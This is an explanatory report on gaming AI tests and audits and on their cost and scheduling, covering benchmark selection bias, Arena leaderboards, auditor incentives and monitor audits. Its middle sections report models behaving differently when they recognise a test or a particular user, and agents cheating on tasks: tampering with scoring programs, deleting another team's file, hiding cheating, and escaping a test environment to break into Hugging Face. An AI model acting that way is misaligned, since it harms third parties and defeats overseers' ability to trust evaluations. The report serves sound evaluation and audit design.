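The audit checklist for the first release of a product like GOV.UK Chat might cover whether answers are accurate and whether the assistant declines to give personal advice. If GDS adds tools that can act for the user, auditors will also need to check what the assistant may do without confirmation and whether the user can undo it. Before each audit, they could compare the checklist with the product's change log and recent complaints. They could also keep a few items unchanged, like the anchors in a test suite, so that results can be compared across audits.

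## How tests and audits are gamed

Test questions can go out of date by accident, for example when they leak into training data. Tests and audits also become less reliable when a developer, a model or an audited company adapts to them, even without any intent to deceive.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a team writes 27 versions of an assistant's system prompt, runs each on the same 500 questions and releases the one with the highest score. Suppose too that all 27 are equally good and would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run. The standard error of each score is

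√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

Some versions will score above 80% by luck. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 83.6%. The team has done nothing dishonest, but it will report an improvement that users won't get.

The bias from picking the highest-scoring version is about 0.6 standard errors for two versions, 1.5 for 10 and 2.2 for 50, so the first few extra versions add most of it. It is smaller if the versions tend to fail the same questions. If some versions really are better, it still makes sense to pick the one with the highest score, but that score will usually be too high. The same bias builds up more slowly when a team edits one prompt for a year and keeps every edit that raises the score.

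The defence is to keep a second set of questions that isn't used to pick the winner, and to run only the winner on it. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions there and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Arena replied that any company could do this and that it had published the policy in March 2024.

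To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

Arena objected that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it publishes the higher of two scores.

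The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. In one passage, Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points for 20 versions. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed and mixes luck with real differences between versions. Arena's own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

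Judging by the margins of error, luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points to the best version's score. That is nearer to Arena's figure and far less than 100, but it is enough to overtake several competitors. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which means a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard error of about five, as one would expect with more votes.

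This advantage fades as new votes come in. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies can still test several private versions, but the released model's score stays "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release.

Developers can still gain an advantage by training on Arena data, even though the leaderboard collects new votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a model as the judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different.

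### Limiting what a score reveals

Every score reveals a little about the correct answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 400 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%. The participant reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of the 400 sets. The final answers score about 69%, even though the participant has never read a question. On new questions, without earlier scores to use, the participant would score about 50%.

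The Ladder, a method Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for machine-learning competitions, limits this feedback. If a participant's new score beats their previous best by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. With a step of five points, the participant with the random answers would probably see 50% all 400 times and learn almost nothing.

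Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder keeps leaderboard scores accurate even when participants base each submission on earlier feedback. It also worked well on real entries from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. But a participant with many accounts can weaken it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

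The Ladder is poorly suited to detecting regressions, because its score would stay the same if the product got worse. A company could show Ladder scores to the people tuning the product and full scores to a separate team that monitors it.

### Rankings that survived years of reuse

In practice, reusing a test may do less damage than the random-answer example suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Models scored significantly lower on the new images but ranked in almost exactly the same order.

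Each extra point on an old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, the newer models' gains should have shrunk on the new images. The study suggests instead that the new images were slightly harder.

The evidence on language models is only partly consistent. Scores fell by different amounts for different models on the new maths questions in GSM1k and on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified. Differences this large can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

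However, these results probably reflect leaked questions more than repeated use of the scores. Developers train language models on large parts of the public web, which may include the test, whereas ImageNet models learned from images kept separate from the test set. It is still unclear how much repeated selection alone distorts language-model rankings.

### Models that respond to who is asking

In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of how language models respond differently depending on who is asking. Claude Code gives the model the account holder's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues changed this address, along with a stored note of the user's name and job, and kept the task the same.

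The researchers tested 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities outside AI, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude completed about 100 items on each of four tasks. In one task, Claude said what it would do in an ethical dilemma, then how confident it was that it would do it. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, or responded to a borderline harmful request.

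The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence in its own actions was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 percentage points lower. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about as often, but the share of them it reasoned about before answering was 10 percentage points higher.

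Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was suspicious of the borderline requests 7.3 points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects are not evidence about the people themselves and are probably an accident of training.

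Other models behaved similarly. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The people with the largest effects varied by model. In a full run on GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect, and Askell ranked 45th.

The study probably overstates how widespread the effect is, because the researchers expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. For example, they dropped a task in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. They also measured mostly what models said about themselves and how the models answered fixed prompts, so the effect on longer work is unknown.

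An auditor who logs in with a work address may see slightly different behaviour than customers do. The auditor could expose this by sending the same requests from that account and from several ordinary-looking ones. Automated graders need a similar check, since the identity on the account may affect the grades they give. In one study, three of four detailed rubrics closed the gap in grades.

### Models that recognise a test

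Models can also notice that they are being tested. Researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and the MATS training programme studied this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were good at telling tests from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

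More recently, Zhong and colleagues counted how often models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test. The rate was 31% for GLM-4.6 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, but under 3% for the newest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 7.5%.

Newer models may recognise a test without writing that down, so this decline doesn't show that they recognise fewer tests. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 changed their answers significantly with the user's identity, yet mentioned the user or a test in under 2% of cases.

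Testers learn more from comparing a model's behaviour in different settings than from searching its reasoning for the word "test". They can put the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one to see whether the model acts differently. They can also compare test results with failure rates on live traffic, where there is no test to recognise. A difference could have other causes, such as harder requests in one setting, so the two sets of requests need to match closely.

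### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Some models get good scores by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

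Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The tracker and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these rates:

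| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, attempts to cheat ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the test software for answers. They did not always admit it afterwards, and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case.

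InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Cheating can make a regression look like an improvement. Suppose a coding agent solves 60% of its tasks honestly and passes another 5% by cheating, for a score of 65%. After an update, it solves 57% honestly and passes another 12% by cheating, so its score rises to 69%. A release gate that checks only the score would approve the update.

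Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data, but this doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the scoring program. Testers also have to keep that program and the answers out of the agent's reach, restrict its internet access, and read some of the runs that passed. Staff at AISI check runs by hand to make sure cheating hasn't affected the results AISI publishes.

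### How companies can influence an audit

The simplest way for a company to get a favourable audit is to agree on a narrow scope that leaves out its riskiest systems. Auditors can make this harder to hide by listing in their report what they asked to examine and what the company refused.

Advance notice helps a company gather records and make staff available, but it also gives the company time to improve the product temporarily. It could tighten a filter or switch off an unreliable tool until the auditors leave. To detect this, auditors can test the product through ordinary accounts on random dates before the visit and request stored conversations from weeks they choose. If the failure rate was 4% in the months before the audit and 1% during it, they can ask the company what changed.

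A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Audit firms know that a reputation for leniency can bring them business, even if nobody asks for a false report.

Auditors may also become more lenient as they get to know a company. After several years they may have friends among the staff, hope to work there, or have accepted the company's assumptions. Limits on consecutive audits, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, are meant to prevent this, but they also remove people who have learned how the company works.

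### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factory pollution audits. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports pollution readings to the state regulator. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

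Under the old system, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

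- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. It ranged from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

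Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously often just below the limit:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
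| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

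The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters improved. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but there was no comparison group without them. The changes probably also depended on each other. For example, higher pay without repeat readings might only have made false reports more profitable.

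The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries. A second team can recheck some parts of an AI audit, much like a pollution reading, by rerunning a test or regrading a sample of answers. A judgement that a company's safety plan is adequate is harder to recheck, because two honest experts may disagree.

Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, but few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, as they probably would with an AI company. Penalties matter too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants, but the White House accord is voluntary.

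Even so, the experiment suggests that rotation and formal independence rules may not be enough. Gujarat had a three-year rotation limit and severe penalties on paper, but auditors still reported false readings until the experiment changed who paid them and introduced checks on their work.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. Evaluators who are there all year could see how staff handle an alert or a rushed release, and the company would have no scheduled visit to prepare for.

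Embedded evaluators may grow close to the staff they work beside every day. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Changing the evaluators' incentives might help. An outside body could employ them, move them between companies and bar them from taking a job at a company they had recently evaluated. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, but they visited each plant for only about three days a year, so the experiment can't show whether better incentives would overcome daily contact.

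A company could give evaluators desks and invite them to meetings while withholding its most worrying test results. Evaluators would need the right to request any record and a way to report refusals to someone outside the company. The company might object that this puts trade secrets at risk. A partial solution is to let evaluators reveal whether redactions affected their findings, as METR's terms for its November review did.

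Embedded evaluators also need to be checked. A second team that has no contact with the company's staff could repeat a random fifth of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Repeating tests would expose false results but not a failure to ask an awkward question, so the second team would also need to choose some tests of its own.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
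|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Tuning a product to the test, or training on it | The company sees the questions when testers send them to its servers |
| Rotating questions or auditors | Gradual fitting to a test, and familiarity between auditors and staff | New questions may be faulty, and new auditors know less about the company |
| Unannounced checks | Temporary improvements before an audit | The company or the model may recognise the tester's account |
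| Samples of live traffic | Special behaviour during tests | The company may choose which records the auditors see |

Secret questions are hardest to protect when the product runs on the company's own computers. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models to Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. An auditor who plans to reuse secret questions needs either a contract that bars the company from keeping them or a copy of the system that runs on computers the company can't monitor. Without one of these, it is safer to treat each question as public after its first use.

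Live traffic is probably the hardest of these to game, because improving the results generally means treating real users better. Auditors have to draw the sample themselves from complete records. Otherwise, the company can leave out the worst conversations. Some dangerous requests, such as those for help making a weapon, are rare in live traffic, so auditors still have to write tests for them. An unannounced test from an ordinary account gives the company and the model the least opportunity to prepare.

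## What testing and auditing cost, and how often to do them

New questions, unannounced checks and second audit teams make results harder to game, but they add to the cost. A single check can cost from a fraction of a cent to more than $1 million, and the cost of each kind largely determines how often it is worth doing.

### What automated checks cost

The short change-detecting probes are the cheapest checks. Hourly log-probability tracking of GPT-4.1 costs 14 cents a year, and the text-only method costs $2.20. The text-only method would cost about 52 cents a year on the cheaper services that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. They found that in September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which would raise the yearly cost of log-probability tracking to as much as $1.70.

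Quality tests cost far more because the system has to do real work. MarginLab's 50 daily coding tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's per-token prices, or $36,500 to $55,000 a year. The project pays much less because it uses a $200 monthly subscription.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests agents on 300 tasks in copies of ordinary web applications. One run cost $166 with OpenAI's Codex and $386 with Claude Code, and both completed 62.3% of the tasks. An older Claude model in a simpler agent program cost about $800 and completed only 25.3%. These prices exclude the cost of hosting the applications.

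*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives prices of $715 to $935 for running each of three leading models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or less than $2 a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a much wider range, from 8 cents to $32 a task, depending on the model and the software around it. Someone still choosing a model can use that range to lower their costs, but a team monitoring its own product has to test the system its users get.

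Grading is usually a small part of the cost. It added less than $4 to each coding-agent run in *WebArena-Pro*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives prices from about 1 cent to $4.11 per 1,000 judgments. At those prices, a million judgments a day on live traffic would cost between $13 and $4,110 a day. For 300 agent tasks, the difference hardly matters, so the team can choose the most accurate grader.

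Repeating tests to get a reliable result multiplies the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a leaderboard for which running nine models on nine agent benchmarks once cost about $40,000. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best reduction for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Such shortcuts are risky for regression testing because a small set of questions can rank models correctly and still leave out a topic that an update breaks.

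Shi and colleagues instead save money within each task by stopping an agent once software can predict whether it will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved about a third of the input tokens and changed each agent's score by an average of 1.1 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many comparisons, but a team looking for a two-point drop after an update would have to check that the error from stopping early was the same before and after it.

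*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmarking is getting more expensive overall, even though the price of a given level of model performance is falling.

### What expert reviewers and auditors cost

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, collected 3,069 judgments of AI-written legal work from practising lawyers. The paper values the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on who supplied the lawyers, for a total of about $48,500, or nearly $16 a judgment. This is an estimate of what the work was worth, because many of the lawyers worked for free. At $16 each, 500 human labels for correcting an automated grader would cost about $8,000. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

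The form of the question also affects the cost. The lawyers took less than half as long to choose the better of two documents as to score documents against a rubric. Their choices matched the quality differences that Yang and colleagues had built into the documents 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric scores. A team checking for a regression could therefore show reviewers the old and new answers side by side, though this wouldn't show whether either answer was good enough.

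Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", what a full audit of a frontier AI company would cost. An audit of GOV.UK Chat would probably cost less, since GDS doesn't train its own models.

| Check | Price | How often | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token probe of GPT-4.1 | Far below 1 cent | Hourly | $0.14 |
| 50 coding tasks (MarginLab) | $100–150 | Daily | $36,500–55,000 |
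| 300 web tasks | $166–800 | Weekly | $8,600–41,600 |
| Audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level | $300,000–600,000 | Yearly | $300,000–600,000 |
| Audit at AAL-2 | About $1 million or more | Yearly | About $1 million or more |
| Audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Continuous | Several million dollars |

### Costs that the price leaves out

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats an estimate that running evaluations can take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on language models in production. The estimate doesn't include paying people to write the questions. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues paid physicians about 860,000 yen (roughly $5,500 at 155 yen to the dollar) to adapt 80 medical test conversations for Japan. They planned an hour of physicians' time for each conversation, even though they started from existing questions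 and AI-written drafts.

Maintaining a test suite can cost more than running it. If a team replaces 100 of the suite's 600 questions each month, and each new question takes an hour of expert time at $125, the team will spend $150,000 a year on new questions.

False alarms also take up staff time. A daily test at the 5% significance level produces about nine false reports of a decline each year. If an engineer spends a day investigating each one, at $1,000 a day, they add about $9,000 a year. One false alarm from the 14-cent probe would cost thousands of times as much as running the probe for a year, which is a good reason for the strict threshold that Chauvin and colleagues used.

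An audit also takes the time of the company's staff, who have to find records, set up access and sit for interviews. If eight employees spend three weeks on it, at $5,000 a week each, the audit costs the company $120,000 on top of the fee.

The last hidden cost is the harm a fault does before anyone notices it. Suppose an assistant has 20,000 conversations a day, a fault spoils 1% of them, and each of those conversations costs about $14 in repeat calls and corrections. The fault then costs about $1 million a year while it lasts. The harm from errors such as missed benefit payments or bad medical advice is much harder to price.

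### The best interval between checks

Checking more often costs more but shortens the time that faults go undetected. Let c be the cost of one check, T the time between checks in years, λ the number of faults that begin each year, and h the harm that one undetected fault does in a year. For now, we assume that every check finds every fault.

There are 1/T checks a year, so they cost c/T. Each fault waits T/2 on average for the next check and does hT/2 of harm in that time. The total is

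yearly cost = c/T + λhT/2.

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (λh)).

With two faults a year and $1 million of harm a year from each, the best interval for a $450,000 audit is

√(900,000 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.67 years, or about eight months.

For a $150 test run, it is

√(300 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.012 years, or four to five days.

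| | $450,000 audit | $150 test run |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | About 8 months | 4–5 days |
| Spending on checks per year | $671,000 | $12,200 |
| Harm before detection per year | $671,000 | $12,200 |

An audit that takes two months to complete would add another $333,000 of harm a year, but it wouldn't change the best interval.

Nobody knows λ and h precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. If h is four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long. Checking twice or half as often as the best schedule raises the total cost by 25%. Chauvin and colleagues detected 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and 2.2 at the provider Fireworks, which gives a rough guide to λ. Some of those changes may have been harmless, and a team's own edits will cause other faults, so two faults a year is only a plausible guess for λ.

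The example also suggests that audits are a poor way to catch ordinary regressions. If users' complaints would expose each fault within 30 days anyway, two faults a year would do about $164,000 of harm, much less than the price of one audit. For an audit, λ and h should therefore include only the problems that cheaper checks would miss, such as an internal tool with dangerous permissions. These may be rarer but do far more harm.

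Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or semiannual reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They also want extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and software that monitors the product's behaviour continuously. The eight-month interval happens to fall within their six-to-twelve-month range for slow-changing things, but different guesses for λ and h would have given a different interval.

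### When a check can miss the fault

A $150 run of 50 tasks won't find every fault. The delay formula for audits that miss faults applies to tests too. If each check independently finds a fault with probability d, the average delay, before any time for reporting, is

T(1/d − 1/2).

With a daily test that finds the fault one time in ten, the average delay is 9.5 days. A monthly check that never misses takes about 15 days, so the weak test is still faster. Putting the new delay into the cost formula gives

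T = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2))).

If each run costs $150 and d = 10%, the best interval is about one day, which is also MarginLab's schedule. The total cost rises from about $24,500 to $107,000 a year, split evenly between test runs and harm.

As d approaches zero, the delay grows without limit, and at d = 0 the test never finds the fault, however often it runs. For example, a provider might save money at busy times by making the model end its replies sooner. A one-token probe would miss this because the first token would stay the same. Similarly, Anthropic's weeks of narrow tests missed the harm done by an instruction telling Claude Code to write shorter replies.

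Real tests also break the assumption of independence, because every run of the same suite has the same blind spots. Suppose that a suite has a 50% chance per run of catching 70% of faults, and no chance of catching the other 30%. Its average detection rate is 35%. If the runs were independent for every fault, ten of them would miss only

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

of faults. In fact they would miss

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 30%.

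This suite, run daily, takes an average of 1.5 days to find the faults it can detect. Running it hourly would find them only a little more than a day sooner and would still miss the rest. The team would do better to spend the money on new questions, or on people who might notice what the suite doesn't cover.

Saving money on each run can cause tests to miss capabilities and faults. AISI has found that tests with modest computing budgets understate what agents can do on cybersecurity tasks. A team that limits an agent to 20 steps won't see a fault that appears only at step 40.

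### Who pays

A company that sets its own schedule will probably count only the harm it has to pay for. If users bear three quarters of the harm, the company's h is a quarter of the true figure, and the interval that is best for the company is twice as long as the one that is best for everyone. This is an argument for requiring audits or making companies pay for more of the harm.

Outsiders may care about the harm an AI system does but be unable to afford the tests. Hugging Face reports that money now limits academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists more than technical ability does. One run of a leading model on GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost $2,829. A developer, a university and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same run because they publish only a final score. Sharing the full outputs would let others regrade them or look for different faults. It would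 also make it easier to train models on the questions, so sharing suits public benchmarks better than secret tests.

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most outside assessment of the most advanced AI. Governments also fund some, and Brundage and colleagues give the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding as £66 million. They want auditors to depend less on the companies they examine, and suggest that insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular one. The Gujarat experiment supports a central fund, though it changed several other things at the same time.

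An audit can also burden a small company much more than a large one. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product.

### Whether AI is making audits cheaper

AI tools can already do some of an auditor's work, such as drafting test questions, searching records and repeating tests. Hisada and colleagues had a language model draft the Japanese versions of their medical grading criteria. Specialists accepted 80.7% of the drafts and rewrote 4.4% from scratch.

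That reduced the writing, but physicians still had to read every case because the model's estimates of how much work each one needed were too unreliable to show which they could skip. The model also identified some contradictions in the original criteria, but only the physicians caught medical requirements that were redundant or too specific.

There is no good evidence yet that whole audits have become cheaper. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable equipment to reduce costs over time, but they think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow. Interviewing people, negotiating access and resolving disputed judgements will probably stay expensive longer than searching documents.

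Even a useful saving might not change the schedule much. Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 40% of a $450,000 audit. The price falls to $360,000, and the best interval in the earlier example shortens only from about eight months to seven. Quarterly audits would be the best choice only if the price fell to about $62,500.

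## How automated tests and human audits are combined

Weekly human audits would cost too much, and automated tests that run every night can't interview people. An organisation that uses both methods has to decide what to check with each, how often to use it, and what to do when either finds a problem.

### Matching each check to the pace of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each safety or security claim about as often as its subject changes. They therefore combine periodic governance reviews, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and continuous monitoring. A review after a release or incident should establish whether the controls worked and the decisions were sound. The monitoring software should log changes and raise an alert when the system departs from what the auditors certified.

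A single claim, such as that GOV.UK Chat never gives personal tax advice, may need all three kinds of check. This claim depends on a written policy that may stay the same for a year, a filter that engineers adjust between releases, and the model's replies, which a supplier could change overnight. Auditors can read the policy annually and examine the filter whenever it changes, while software can send requests for personal tax advice every night and check that the assistant declines them. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues describe, a lead auditor then combines the evidence.

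The audit schedule should start from the pace of change, then be adjusted for how much harm a failure could do and how uncertain the auditors are. Governance can also change quickly. If a company dissolves its safety team in March, an auditor due in November should probably come early.

### Findings that expire

Most audit reports carry a date but no indication of how long their conclusions will hold. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when a key assumption fails, so they propose "live certification." The company keeps a current list of the assumptions behind each certificate and tells the auditors about planned changes. After a material change, the certificate is downgraded or carries a warning until someone has reviewed it.

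For GOV.UK Chat, the list might look like this (the findings are invented):

| Finding | Lapses when | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of answers are accurate | The model, system prompt or search component changes, or the mix of topics shifts markedly | Run the test suite and have people grade a fresh sample |
| The assistant declines to give personal tax advice | The model or a filter changes | Run the stored refusal tests and some new ones |
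| Staff open every alert within a day | The on-call team or alert software changes, or a year passes | Have auditors read the alert log and interview staff |

The more conditions a finding has, the sooner it will lapse. Suppose it depends on five things, and each independently has a 10% chance of changing in any month. The chance that all five are unchanged after one month is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%,

and after a year it is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If any change at all cancelled the finding, an annual certificate would almost never last the year.

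Someone has to decide which changes to an AI system are large enough to matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. Financial auditors have thresholds for which errors matter, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, for example for how much a model's capabilities can grow before it needs a new certificate. Other industries offer partial precedents. In aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its approval. But aviation companies change their products far less often than AI companies do, and the effects of an AI update may be subtle.

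Simple rules about which changes cancel an earlier finding are either too broad or too narrow. Counting every edit would cancel the accuracy finding for GOV.UK Chat every day, because the page database behind it changes daily. But if only new models counted, the rule would leave out changes like the system prompt line that made Claude Code worse at programming.

A team could instead judge a change by its effect and reopen a finding only if test scores fall by more than an agreed amount. Scores should be compared with those of the version the auditors examined, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. But a clean result from a narrow suite, like Anthropic's early tests of that line, is weak evidence that an important finding still holds. A reasonable compromise is to reopen findings automatically after a few kinds of change, such as a new model, a weaker filter or a tool that lets the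 assistant act for users, and to use test results to decide whether other changes require it.

### From alerts to audits

*Ongoing monitoring*, the College of Policing's guidance for British police forces, advises them to set thresholds for their AI tools. If a tool breaches one, the force should have people review it, retest and retrain it, and refer it back to the ethics committee. The guidance also advises forces to retest at regular intervals even without a breach, and to watch for upgrades by suppliers.

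Because many alerts are false, a team can respond in stages. Software first repeats the test. If the drop in score persists, staff read 50 conversations on the affected topic. The team calls in outside auditors only if the harm is serious or nobody can explain the fault.

Auditors can also use alerts to decide where to look during a scheduled visit. But the grader flags only the kinds of problems it can detect, so auditors need a random sample of conversations as well.

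### From audits to permanent tests

Suppose auditors ask GOV.UK Chat 50 questions about support for carers, and it gets 12 wrong. The team finds that the search component is missing a group of pages, and repairs the component. To stop the fault from coming back unnoticed, the team writes new questions about carers, adds them to the nightly suite and sets a minimum score for the topic. The team should also run the new questions on the version from before the repair. If that version passes them all, the questions don't test for the fault the auditors found.

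Auditors who wrote 80 questions and used 50 can save the other 30 for the follow-up, when the team still won't have seen them.

Companies can also turn some findings about the organisation into automated checks. If auditors learn that an alert went unopened for 19 days, the company can have software notify a manager whenever an alert stays unopened for more than 24 hours. But no automated test can measure whether engineers feel able to delay a release, so the next auditors will have to ask them again.

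### Audits of the monitors

A week without alerts may mean that the product is working well or that the grader is broken, so a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in one AI company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

Auditors can measure how well a monitor works by planting known faults in a test copy of the product and counting how many trigger alerts. If the monitor detects 14 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 70%, though with so few faults the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Auditors should also check whether staff acted on the alerts. If staff acted on only 10 of the 14, half of the planted faults would have continued.

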